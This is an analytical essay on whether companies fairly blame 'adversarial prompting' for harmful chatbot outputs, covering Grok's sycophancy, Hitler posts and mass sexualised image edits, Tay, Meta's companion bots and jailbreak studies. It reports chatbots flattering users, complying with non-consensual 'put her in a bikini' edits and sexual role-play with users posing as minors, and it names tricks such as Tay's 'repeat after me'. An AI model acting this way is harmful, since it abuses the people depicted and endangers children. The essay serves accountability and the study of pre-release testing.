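# Is "adversarial prompting" a fair explanation for harmful chatbot outputs, and what should testing before release have caught?

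## What the dispute is about and how a chatbot comes to say something harmful

On 20 November 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that Grok, the chatbot his company xAI makes, "was unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me" (MobileSyrup, 2025). The dispute is over when that explanation is fair. It comes up whenever a chatbot praises Hitler or encourages a user in a delusion and its maker replies that people tricked it. Critics tend to reply, as Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* did, that the questions looked straightforward and the trouble began within days of an update.

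Some of the disagreement is about what counts as adversarial prompting. A prompt is the text, images or files a user gives a chatbot. Adversarial prompting means wording or sequencing a request so that the chatbot produces what it would otherwise decline or avoid. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets past a safeguard that would have stopped the plain request. Ordinary use covers requests from people who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail, including long, emotional and badly worded ones. Some researchers define "prompt" much more broadly. The glossary in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) also counts instructions, earlier conversation and retrieved documents. Under that definition, "the prompt caused it" would be true of nearly every output, even when the company wrote the words that mattered, so the narrower meaning is the useful one for this dispute.

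### The parts that shape an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one). The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. An answer therefore depends on the numbers inside the model, its weights, and on all the text the model receives, its context. As a formula:

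P(answer | system prompt, memory, retrieved pages, conversation so far, prompt; weights)

This is the probability of an answer given everything to the right of the bar. The user writes the prompt and part of the conversation. The company writes or selects most of the rest. Filters and chance then affect the output.

A chatbot given the harmless prompt "Suggest a name for my cat" might answer "Luna", but any of these parts could have changed that answer.

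Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a huge collection of books, articles and social media posts, some of them hateful. In post-training, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company trains the model on good example answers, then has it write its own, scores those with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring can have side effects. In one case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

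The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's words, usually out of the user's sight. When people chose ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, the system prompt called for playful language. Their conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly eighty times the rate elsewhere in ChatGPT. During training, however, goblin mentions grew by almost the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. Both the weights and the system prompt contributed, and nobody could have told from a single goblin mention how much each did.

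Many chatbots also search the web, or in Grok's case posts on X, and add what they find to the context. Even a plain question can bring in harmful material this way. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. According to xAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler", a name Grok had used for itself earlier that month. The subject of the question also affects what a chatbot looks up. The news site The Decoder noted that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views when asked about US immigration policy, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

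Stored memory is what the software keeps about a user between conversations, often as a short profile. If the profile describes an astronomer, the chatbot may name the cat "Kepler". Memory can also affect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their interests. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and had several models give personal advice with and without that background. When a profile drawn from the chats was added, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that a one-paragraph profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points if it matched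 the user, while somebody else's profile made little difference. OpenAI reports that memory made flattery worse in some cases in its own product, but that there was no evidence of a broad increase.

The earlier conversation also affects the answer. After a long chat about pasta, "Gnocchi" becomes a likely name. On a public site, the conversation can include posts by strangers, so the words that influence the answer may not come from the person who asked the question. This matters for Grok because people summon it by tagging it in a thread. xAI partly blamed Grok's Hitler posts of July 2025 on instructions that made the chatbot follow the tone of earlier posts, including hateful ones, in an explanation reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

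*How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes filters that use simple rules and small language models to check questions before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. A crude filter might refuse a harmless cat name because it resembles a slur. If someone loosens a filter, users may see a bad answer for the first time, even though the model may have been producing it for months.

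Chance also plays a part, because the software draws each next word at random according to the probabilities rather than always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words come up. The same cat question may therefore get "Pepper" on another try. Refusals vary in the same way, so a screenshot shows only one of the replies a chatbot might have given. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got responses that switched at least once between refusing, partly answering and complying. Even at a single temperature of 1.0, five tries produced a switch for roughly 12 to 24%. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the type of request mattered: responses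 varied most for copyrighted text and were very consistent for self-harm.

The software around a model may affect how well it performs in a real product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the ordinary chat window and through the API, which gives programmers more direct access to the model. Even with memory switched off and, where possible, web search too, the chatbots scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the 4.5-point average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 over the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the companies ran exactly the same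 model behind both routes, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves.

Such gaps don't always go in the same direction either. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, through the API as in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

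### What an update is

An update is any change the company makes to the model, the system prompt, the filters or the surrounding software. Some updates retrain the model. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in its first year, each combining many small adjustments to the training. Editing one line of the system prompt can change behaviour as much as retraining does. The system prompt is part of the context for every answer to every user, so under the formula above, a new sentence in it shifts the probabilities for all those answers, just as new weights do. Developers also train models to give the system prompt's instructions priority over the user's.

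*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that Anthropic added to its coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 to make the tool less wordy. The instruction limited text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the system prompt to see what each did, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.7 and the model before it. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. The same post traces other complaints to two changes that, like the instruction, involved no retraining: a lower default for how long the model reasons, and a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.

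xAI's troubles suggest that swings much larger than a 3% drop are possible. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a user asked Grok about a baseball pitcher's pay in May 2025 and got a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and, according to The Decoder, restored the old one. It blamed three lines of instructions for the Hitler posts two months later. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people."

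In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was the more likely cause of what happened in July. He was speaking before xAI published its explanation, though, and xAI says it found the three lines by removing instructions and watching what changed. That is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but outsiders can't easily check it. Willison pointed out that one of the three lines appears nowhere in the history of the system prompts xAI had published.

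Companies also use system prompts to counteract the effects of training, which is perhaps the clearest sign that both shape the same behaviour. When a retrained GPT-4o proved badly sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce much of the damage, and only then began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A year later, it added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to deal with the goblins there. Because a system prompt can be changed quickly, the change can also reach the public with less scrutiny than a new model would get.

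People outside the company may not know that anything has changed. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint, under the same name, two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

### How companies test before release

Pre-release stress testing means any testing intended to expose failures before an update reaches the public. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode describes the usual kinds.

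- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail, so that developers can fix the faults. The testers play the part of the hostile or careless user.
- A fixed evaluation set is a standing list of prompts with a scoring rule. Developers run it on each new version and compare the scores with the old ones.
- In expert hands-on testing, people who know how the chatbot ought to behave spend time talking to it and judge whether something is off. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks".
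- An A/B test gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use, with those of the old version. The participants are real customers, so a harmful fault can already reach some of them at this stage.

### Three questions that people run together

What caused the output is a factual question about the parts described above. To answer it, we can ask whether the same prompt would have produced the output on last week's version, and whether a plainer prompt would have produced it on this one. The answer to each can be partly yes. After the Hitler posts, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which implicates both the users and a defect in the product. Messing thought the remark had some validity, since it is hard to train a model to withstand every jailbreak, but doubted that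 jailbreaks explained all of the pro-Nazi posts.

The cause of a fault doesn't determine whether testing could have found it. Anthropic's idle-session bug was entirely the company's doing, but it got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product because it appeared only in an unusual situation. A user can also deliberately provoke a chatbot with a trick that any competent red team would have tried early in testing.

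The question of who is responsible is ethical, and in some cases legal. The answers to the other two questions help with it but don't settle it. Full Fact concedes that no engineer can consider every possible input, but still concludes that makers should take responsibility for whatever their chatbots produce, because human choices shaped it. Someone could reasonably accept that concession and still reject the conclusion.

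Defenders of the manipulation explanation argue that a determined person can push almost any chatbot into almost any output, so a shocking reply is evidence about that person's efforts more than about the product. Critics argue that the prompts were the kind any maker should expect, the company's own changes made the output likely, and ordinary testing would have exposed it before release.

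## The case that user manipulation explains the output

A company that blames its users for harmful outputs may mean that no test could have found the prompt, that the public has seen a misleading selection of replies, that the testers behaved unlike other users, or that any useful chatbot is somewhat easy to steer. These claims need different evidence, and a company can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

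### Nobody can test every prompt

A typical model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, so there are about 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of only 20 tokens, far too many to test. Testers don't need to try them all, because nearly all are gibberish and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. But they do have to guess which differences in wording matter, and an attacker only needs to find one place where they guessed wrong.

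Attackers still find weak spots in leading models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an AI model to attack three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from fraud to malware. Franco tried each request with the same two kinds of attack, making 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

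| Model | Confirmed successes | Success rate | Attempts that got any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 426 | 2.72% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 902 | 5.76% | 91.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 8.19% | 76.4% |

The ranking is less certain than the decimals make it look. Franco used a different attacker model on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, and Opus 4.8 ranks worst if one or two judges are enough to count an attack as successful. The filters and system prompts of a finished product, which were absent from these API tests, would probably lower all three rates. Still, no model's rate came close to zero, which is the finding the companies' argument depends on.

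Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee a lasting fix either. One kind of attack succeeded on 10.17% of child-safety requests with Fable 5 and 5.49% with Fable 5.1, but its overall success rate tripled.

This evidence excuses a particular output only if the company can show that a user deliberately sought it. The company's logs should contain the user's failed attempts or the odd wording that produced the output, and a plain version of the same request should not produce it. All of Franco's requests were harmful, so the rates don't measure how often a harmless question gets a harmful answer.

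The best objection comes from the same study. About half of the successful attacks that adjusted to the model's replies worked at the first step, and the campaign took days and involved no human expert. A company could run the same search before release. The vast number of possible prompts is a good excuse for missing obscure failures, but not for missing those an automated search finds almost at once.

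### Tay and the coordinated attack

The clearest case of organised manipulation is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that within hours someone posted a link to the account on the message board 4chan and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Microsoft suspended Tay after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* criticises many news stories for ignoring the deliberate effort and treating Tay as a reflection of online conversation in general.

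Peter Lee, a research executive at Microsoft, gave the company's account two days after Tay's launch. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes its main claims. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and "stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions". He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, but said Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

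The attack explains some of Tay's tweets better than others. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, after a search through the tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies. A user wrote "repeat after me", followed by something vile, and Tay repeated it. Because users dictated the words, these tweets are evidence of little except that Tay would repeat things.

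Tay wrote some of its other offensive messages without anyone dictating them. During an unremarkable chat, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes an exchange in which the reporter teased Tay for failing to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a remark about Swift and rape. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and, within the same 15 hours, declared its love for feminism.

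The cause of these undictated tweets is less clear. IEEE Spectrum attributes the Gervais reply to language that trolls had taught Tay, which would still be manipulation, though not by the person who asked. MIT Technology Review points to nasty tweets in Tay's training data, which would make Microsoft responsible. To clear itself of blame for these tweets too, Microsoft would have had to ask the launch version of Tay the same questions, before any user had taught it anything, and get harmless answers.

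Miller and colleagues object that software which learns from the public always has this kind of vulnerability, so its developers should expect an attack even if they can't predict its form. They add that human monitoring in the first 24 hours would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public and left the attackers without an audience. Monitoring would have been difficult because Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, although Microsoft could have slowed it down. The lack of simpler safeguards is harder to excuse. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst cited by MIT Technology Review, said that Microsoft should have filtered words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide". Tay also should never have been able to repeat users' comments on request, since asking a chatbot to repeat a slur is about the first thing a hostile tester would try. Lee's statement, at least as Miller and colleagues quote it,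 leaves it unclear whether Microsoft knew of the vulnerability before launch.

Most chatbots today don't update their weights during conversations, so a crowd can't retrain them by talking to them. But a crowd can post text that chatbots find online, as happened when Grok 4 searched for its surname and picked up the MechaHitler meme.

### Screenshots are a selected sample

People post the reply that went wrong. They rarely post the attempts that failed, and they may crop out the turns that led up to it. With enough people trying, even a very rare fault will surface. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving an offensive answer to some question and 50,000 people ask it. The chance that at least one of them gets the offensive answer is

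1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The resulting screenshot would look exactly like one from a chatbot that gave the offensive answer every time. OpenAI has made a similar argument in court, accusing the New York Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain copies of articles.

Some screenshots are fake. In May 2024 people shared absurd and dangerous advice from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Google's reply, *AI Overviews*, mentions "a large number of faked screenshots", including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy, and says those answers never appeared. It also describes nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. But Google admitted that some odd and inaccurate summaries were real, generally for uncommon searches.

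Selective sharing of screenshots affects how common an output seems, but a genuine screenshot still proves that the output is possible, and for some outputs that is bad enough. Other people can also try the prompt themselves. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports doing so and confirming that Google was advising people to eat one to three rocks a day, an idea that came from the satirical site The Onion. If a bad answer comes up again on the first retry, it is very unlikely to be a 1 in 10,000 event.

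A company that complains about selective screenshots usually has the missing evidence on its own servers. It could publish the earlier turns with the user's permission, or at least say how many attempts the user made and how often other people got the same answer. A sample of answers would be better still, because it can show how often a problem occurs, which a collection of screenshots cannot. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, found AI Overviews accurate about 90% of the time, though an accuracy rate is only weak evidence about harm.

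### Contrived tests and the dispute over Meta's chatbots

A complete and accurate transcript can also mislead if the tester acted in ways real users don't. Meta made this objection to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025).

The Journal's reporters had learned that some of Meta's staff were worried about how its chatbots treated minors. Over several months, posing as people of different ages, they held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and with chatbots that users had created on its platforms. They gave Instagram an age of 13 for some accounts and began some conversations by stating an age and school grade. Both kinds of chatbot took part in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors, and Meta AI often worked the user's age into the story. Meta AI also often refused or changed the subject,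 but the reporters could regularly get past this with a simple follow-up request.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said "the use-case of this product in the way described is so manufactured" that it was "hypothetical", and referred to people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products". Meta had used much the same defence a year earlier, when the Journal tested what Instagram recommended to young teenagers. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Users as Young as 13* (2024), Meta spokesman Andy Stone called that test "an artificial experiment". The Journal itself compared its chatbot methods to red-teaming, which can expose faults that don't show up in common use.

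Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over 30 days from Meta AI and AI Studio, its platform for custom chatbots (Gülen, 2025, *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users*). Accounts of the Journal's investigation often include this figure, but it isn't in the archived text of the Journal's article. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* credits it to the technology site TechCrunch, so Meta may have provided it separately.

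A rate of 0.02% is one response in 5,000. As reported, the figure came without the total number of responses, a definition of sexual content or an account of how Meta detected it. It presumably also leaves out teenagers who gave a false age when they signed up. Even if it is accurate, it averages over everything teenagers asked, including help with homework, whereas the Journal examined what happens once a teenager starts a romantic scene. Meta's figure and the Journal's findings could easily both be true. For example, if one response in 1,000 came from such scenes and all the sexual content arose there, an overall rate of 0.02% would mean that 20% of the responses in those scenes were sexual.

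To make its case, Meta would have to show that teenagers seldom start such scenes and that the chatbots usually behave properly when they do. The evidence in the Journal's article suggests otherwise. People familiar with the work told the paper that "companionship", often with a romantic side, was the main way people used Meta's AI personas. An employee wrote in an internal note that Meta AI would break its rules within a few prompts "even if you tell the AI you are 13", which suggests that it didn't take hours of manipulation. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, also found that Meta AI would engage with sexual content. According to the news site Common Dreams, Reuters revealed in August 2025 that internal Meta rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which makes it difficult to call such use hypothetical.

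Meta nevertheless changed its products after the Journal shared its findings. It stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play by giving them a separate version that refused to go beyond kissing. It also sharply limited explicit audio in the voices of celebrities such as the wrestler and actor John Cena. But shortly before publication, the Journal's reporters found that Meta AI still often allowed sexual scenarios when a user claimed to be underage. Days after the article appeared, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that several test accounts with under-18 birthdates got an error page.

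After the Reuters story, Meta announced further restrictions. It said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic and sexual conversations with teenagers and would limit teenagers to personas meant for education and creativity, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). Companies sometimes change products just to end bad publicity, so the changes alone don't prove the Journal right. But Meta's spokesperson Stephanie Otway also admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem existed only in a contrived test.

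### A chatbot that follows instructions can be led

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and stay in a role because users want that, but the same training lets people lead a chatbot to produce harmful output. A chatbot that can write a convincing villain for a novelist can also write one for a troll. Developers can make a chatbot refuse more often, but that also makes it less useful to ordinary users. Microsoft's replacement for Tay, Zo, shut down conversations about politics and religion. IEEE Spectrum reports that it left with a line like "im better than u bye" if someone kept pressing.

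Franco's results give the argument some support. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate of the three Claude models, but it also gave no reply to 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded 9.74% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.13% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the difference between those two models under that kind of attack came from how often they gave no reply. Giving no reply has no downside when every request is harmful, but Franco didn't measure how many harmless requests each model would have turned away.

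To make this case, a company would have to show, with numbers, that a safeguard strong enough to stop the output would also have blocked a good deal of legitimate use. Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" doesn't show this, because a less compliant Grok might have been just as useful.

The trade-off between safety and usefulness is also weaker than the argument implies. When attacks made a single attempt at persuasion, 3.07% of Opus 4.8's replies were harmful, compared with 9.50% of Fable 5.1's, even though Opus 4.8 replied to more of the attempts overall. The tests used different attacker models, which may account for part of that gap. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI engaged with hate speech and eating disorders yet refused legitimate questions about friendships and growing up, so a chatbot like that could become both safer and more useful.

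Where a real trade-off exists, the company chooses how to make it. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. The Journal reports that Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals, but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened the rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, although staff warned that this would give underage users access to sexual role-play. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. If the Journal's sources are right, Meta gave up a chatbot that was harder to manipulate to make the product more engaging.

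## The case that these are ordinary failures

Critics rarely see a company's logs, so they rely on public evidence. They say that the prompts were plain, that many unconnected people got the same result within hours, that the company stopped the outputs by changing its own system, and that the company has blamed its users before. The strength of these arguments varies by case, and the best-documented case involves pictures rather than text.

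### Grok's edited photographs

In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. A Reuters report, carried in Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), describes what happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw people asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini and assumed it would refuse, but it complied. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions.

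Musk publicised the feature himself on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. Grok's output then rose from 311,762 images over nine days to more than 4.4 million over the next nine, up to 8 January.

X responded on 8 January by limiting image creation through the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, the German broadcaster DW reported, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also said it would stop all users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

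The same day, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, which he said would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added, in a post quoted by Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* (2026): "There may be times when adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected", in which case "we fix the bug immediately". In context, the remark is about illegal images, and Musk didn't clearly claim that hackers were behind the millions of bikini pictures. Critics who read it that way are attacking a claim that is harder to defend than the one he made.

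### The requests were plain

When a user says exactly what they want and the chatbot provides it, adversarial prompting is not needed to explain the output. Reuters reviewed public requests to Grok over ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put somebody in a bikini. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more. One user wrote "Put her into a very transparent mini-bikini", and Grok replaced the woman's clothes with a flesh-coloured two-piece. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most prominent words in requests for images.

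The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a later Reuters test in which reporters gave Grok reasons to refuse. Six men and three women uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot, which is separate from Grok's public account on X, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating edits. They told the chatbot that the people in the photos hadn't consented. One reporter asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a purple bikini and mentioned not having asked her permission, and Grok produced it.

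| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 prompts that succeeded in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. With so few prompts, the lower success rate in the second round could easily be due to chance. Of the 24 prompts that failed, only seven got a message calling the request inappropriate. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or near-identical prompt that the reporters tried. The comparison shows that other companies' products could already recognise and refuse such requests, though a test by nine reporters can't measure how often real users make them.

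The best reply is that some users did use tricks. The Indian news site The Quint reported that when Grok began to block certain requests, people on Reddit discussed how to reword them. Those reworded prompts are jailbreaks by any definition, and pictures obtained with them fit Musk's description. But people had no reason to reword a request until the plain version stopped working, so rewording can't explain most of the pictures from the first days.

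xAI could also say that the users were malicious, and many of them were. Malice isn't manipulation, though. Someone who asks for a knife in a shop, says what it is for and gets it over the counter hasn't tricked the shopkeeper.

### Many people got the same result

Grok produced millions of harmful pictures, whereas a secret trick known to a few people would have produced a limited number. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, separately estimated the total, and Bouchaud measured the share of such pictures in a slightly earlier period.

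| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 3 million of 4.6 million |
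| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | None given |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center classed a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 pictures in the sample met this definition. With a random sample that large, the sampling error in the share is less than one percentage point.

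The definition matters more, because it counts a picture of somebody in swimwear even if that person asked for it, and neither method could establish consent from the picture alone. Bouchaud offers some indirect evidence about consent. Among replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post, although that figure covers every kind of request, including factual questions. The counts are at least of the same order of magnitude. The researcher Genevieve Oh, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, and the Center's total works out at about 11,400 an hour.

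A defender of xAI could reply that these people weren't really unconnected, because they saw one another's requests and copied them. In *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, identified dozens of near-identical prompts and found that more than half of the requests it collected repeated similar language. A viral jailbreak would also produce thousands of bad outputs in a few hours, much as the crowd from 4chan did with Tay.

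High numbers alone don't show that a failure is ordinary, because people copy prompts that work. We also have to look at what they copied. If a successful prompt contains a strange string of characters or an elaborate fiction, its popularity shows only that the trick spread. Here people mostly copied the plain request "put her in a bikini". The repetition also makes the failure harder to excuse, because a filter for a few common phrases could have stopped much of the abuse, as the Centre points out.

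### Sexualised images of children

We can learn much less from the totals about the rarer images that Musk was mainly talking about. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, or 0.5%, and scaled that up to an estimated total of 23,338. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. Bouchaud's sample was the same size but slightly earlier, and it contained 30 pictures of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, less than a third as many.

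The Center's definition includes swimwear, so its estimate could be right even if Grok never produced a naked picture of a child. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 pictures as child sexual abuse material, which the Center's count can't support. Whether each one is illegal depends on the picture and the country. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it was still gathering evidence in October and had reached no finding on illegal content.

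Some sexualised pictures of minors clearly needed no trick. Bouchaud found that a user had asked Grok to show a little girl in a swimsuit at the beach, and that direct requests under teenagers' photos also worked. It is harder for outsiders to tell how users produced the worst material. The publication Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, linked Grok's separate app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. The Reuters test doesn't show whether such images required a trick, because the reporters didn't ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. Adversarial hacking therefore remains a possible explanation for some of the illegal images. xAI could support that explanation by showing investigators the prompts.

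### The company stopped it by changing its own system

A fix doesn't prove that the company was at fault, though critics often treat it as an admission. The company may have patched a flaw that only attackers exploited. Microsoft stopped Tay's offensive tweets by shutting Tay down, for example, but that didn't establish who had caused them.

The kind of fix can still be informative. X's restriction of 8 January reduced the number of people who could ask, so the fall in images that followed is compatible with any explanation. The restriction may not have worked as X described, since The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images. The restriction of 14 January blocked a type of picture regardless of who asked for it. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account then largely ignored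 requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website continued to produce sexual images in private. This looks more like X starting to apply a rule in one place than engineers tracking down a hidden weakness.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early January post from Grok's own account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Grok generates posts on that account, and a chatbot's explanation of its own faults is poor evidence of what engineers found, even when it sounds like an admission by xAI.

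Evidence from after the fix gives the manipulation explanation more support. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised edits of real people, made on request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which users said they were the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

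The cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters produced 56% of them, and the nine most active users produced 20%. People often made a series of small edits or gave Grok a picture of a costume to copy onto the target. We would expect to see persistent users working around a new restriction like this if manipulation were the main problem.

Even so, 669 of the 839 users had only one confirmed case each, and some successful requests were as plain as asking for a black bikini. The 3% rate also doesn't measure how well the restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before January and counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, whereas the earlier estimates counted every picture that looked sexualised.

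### Tessa

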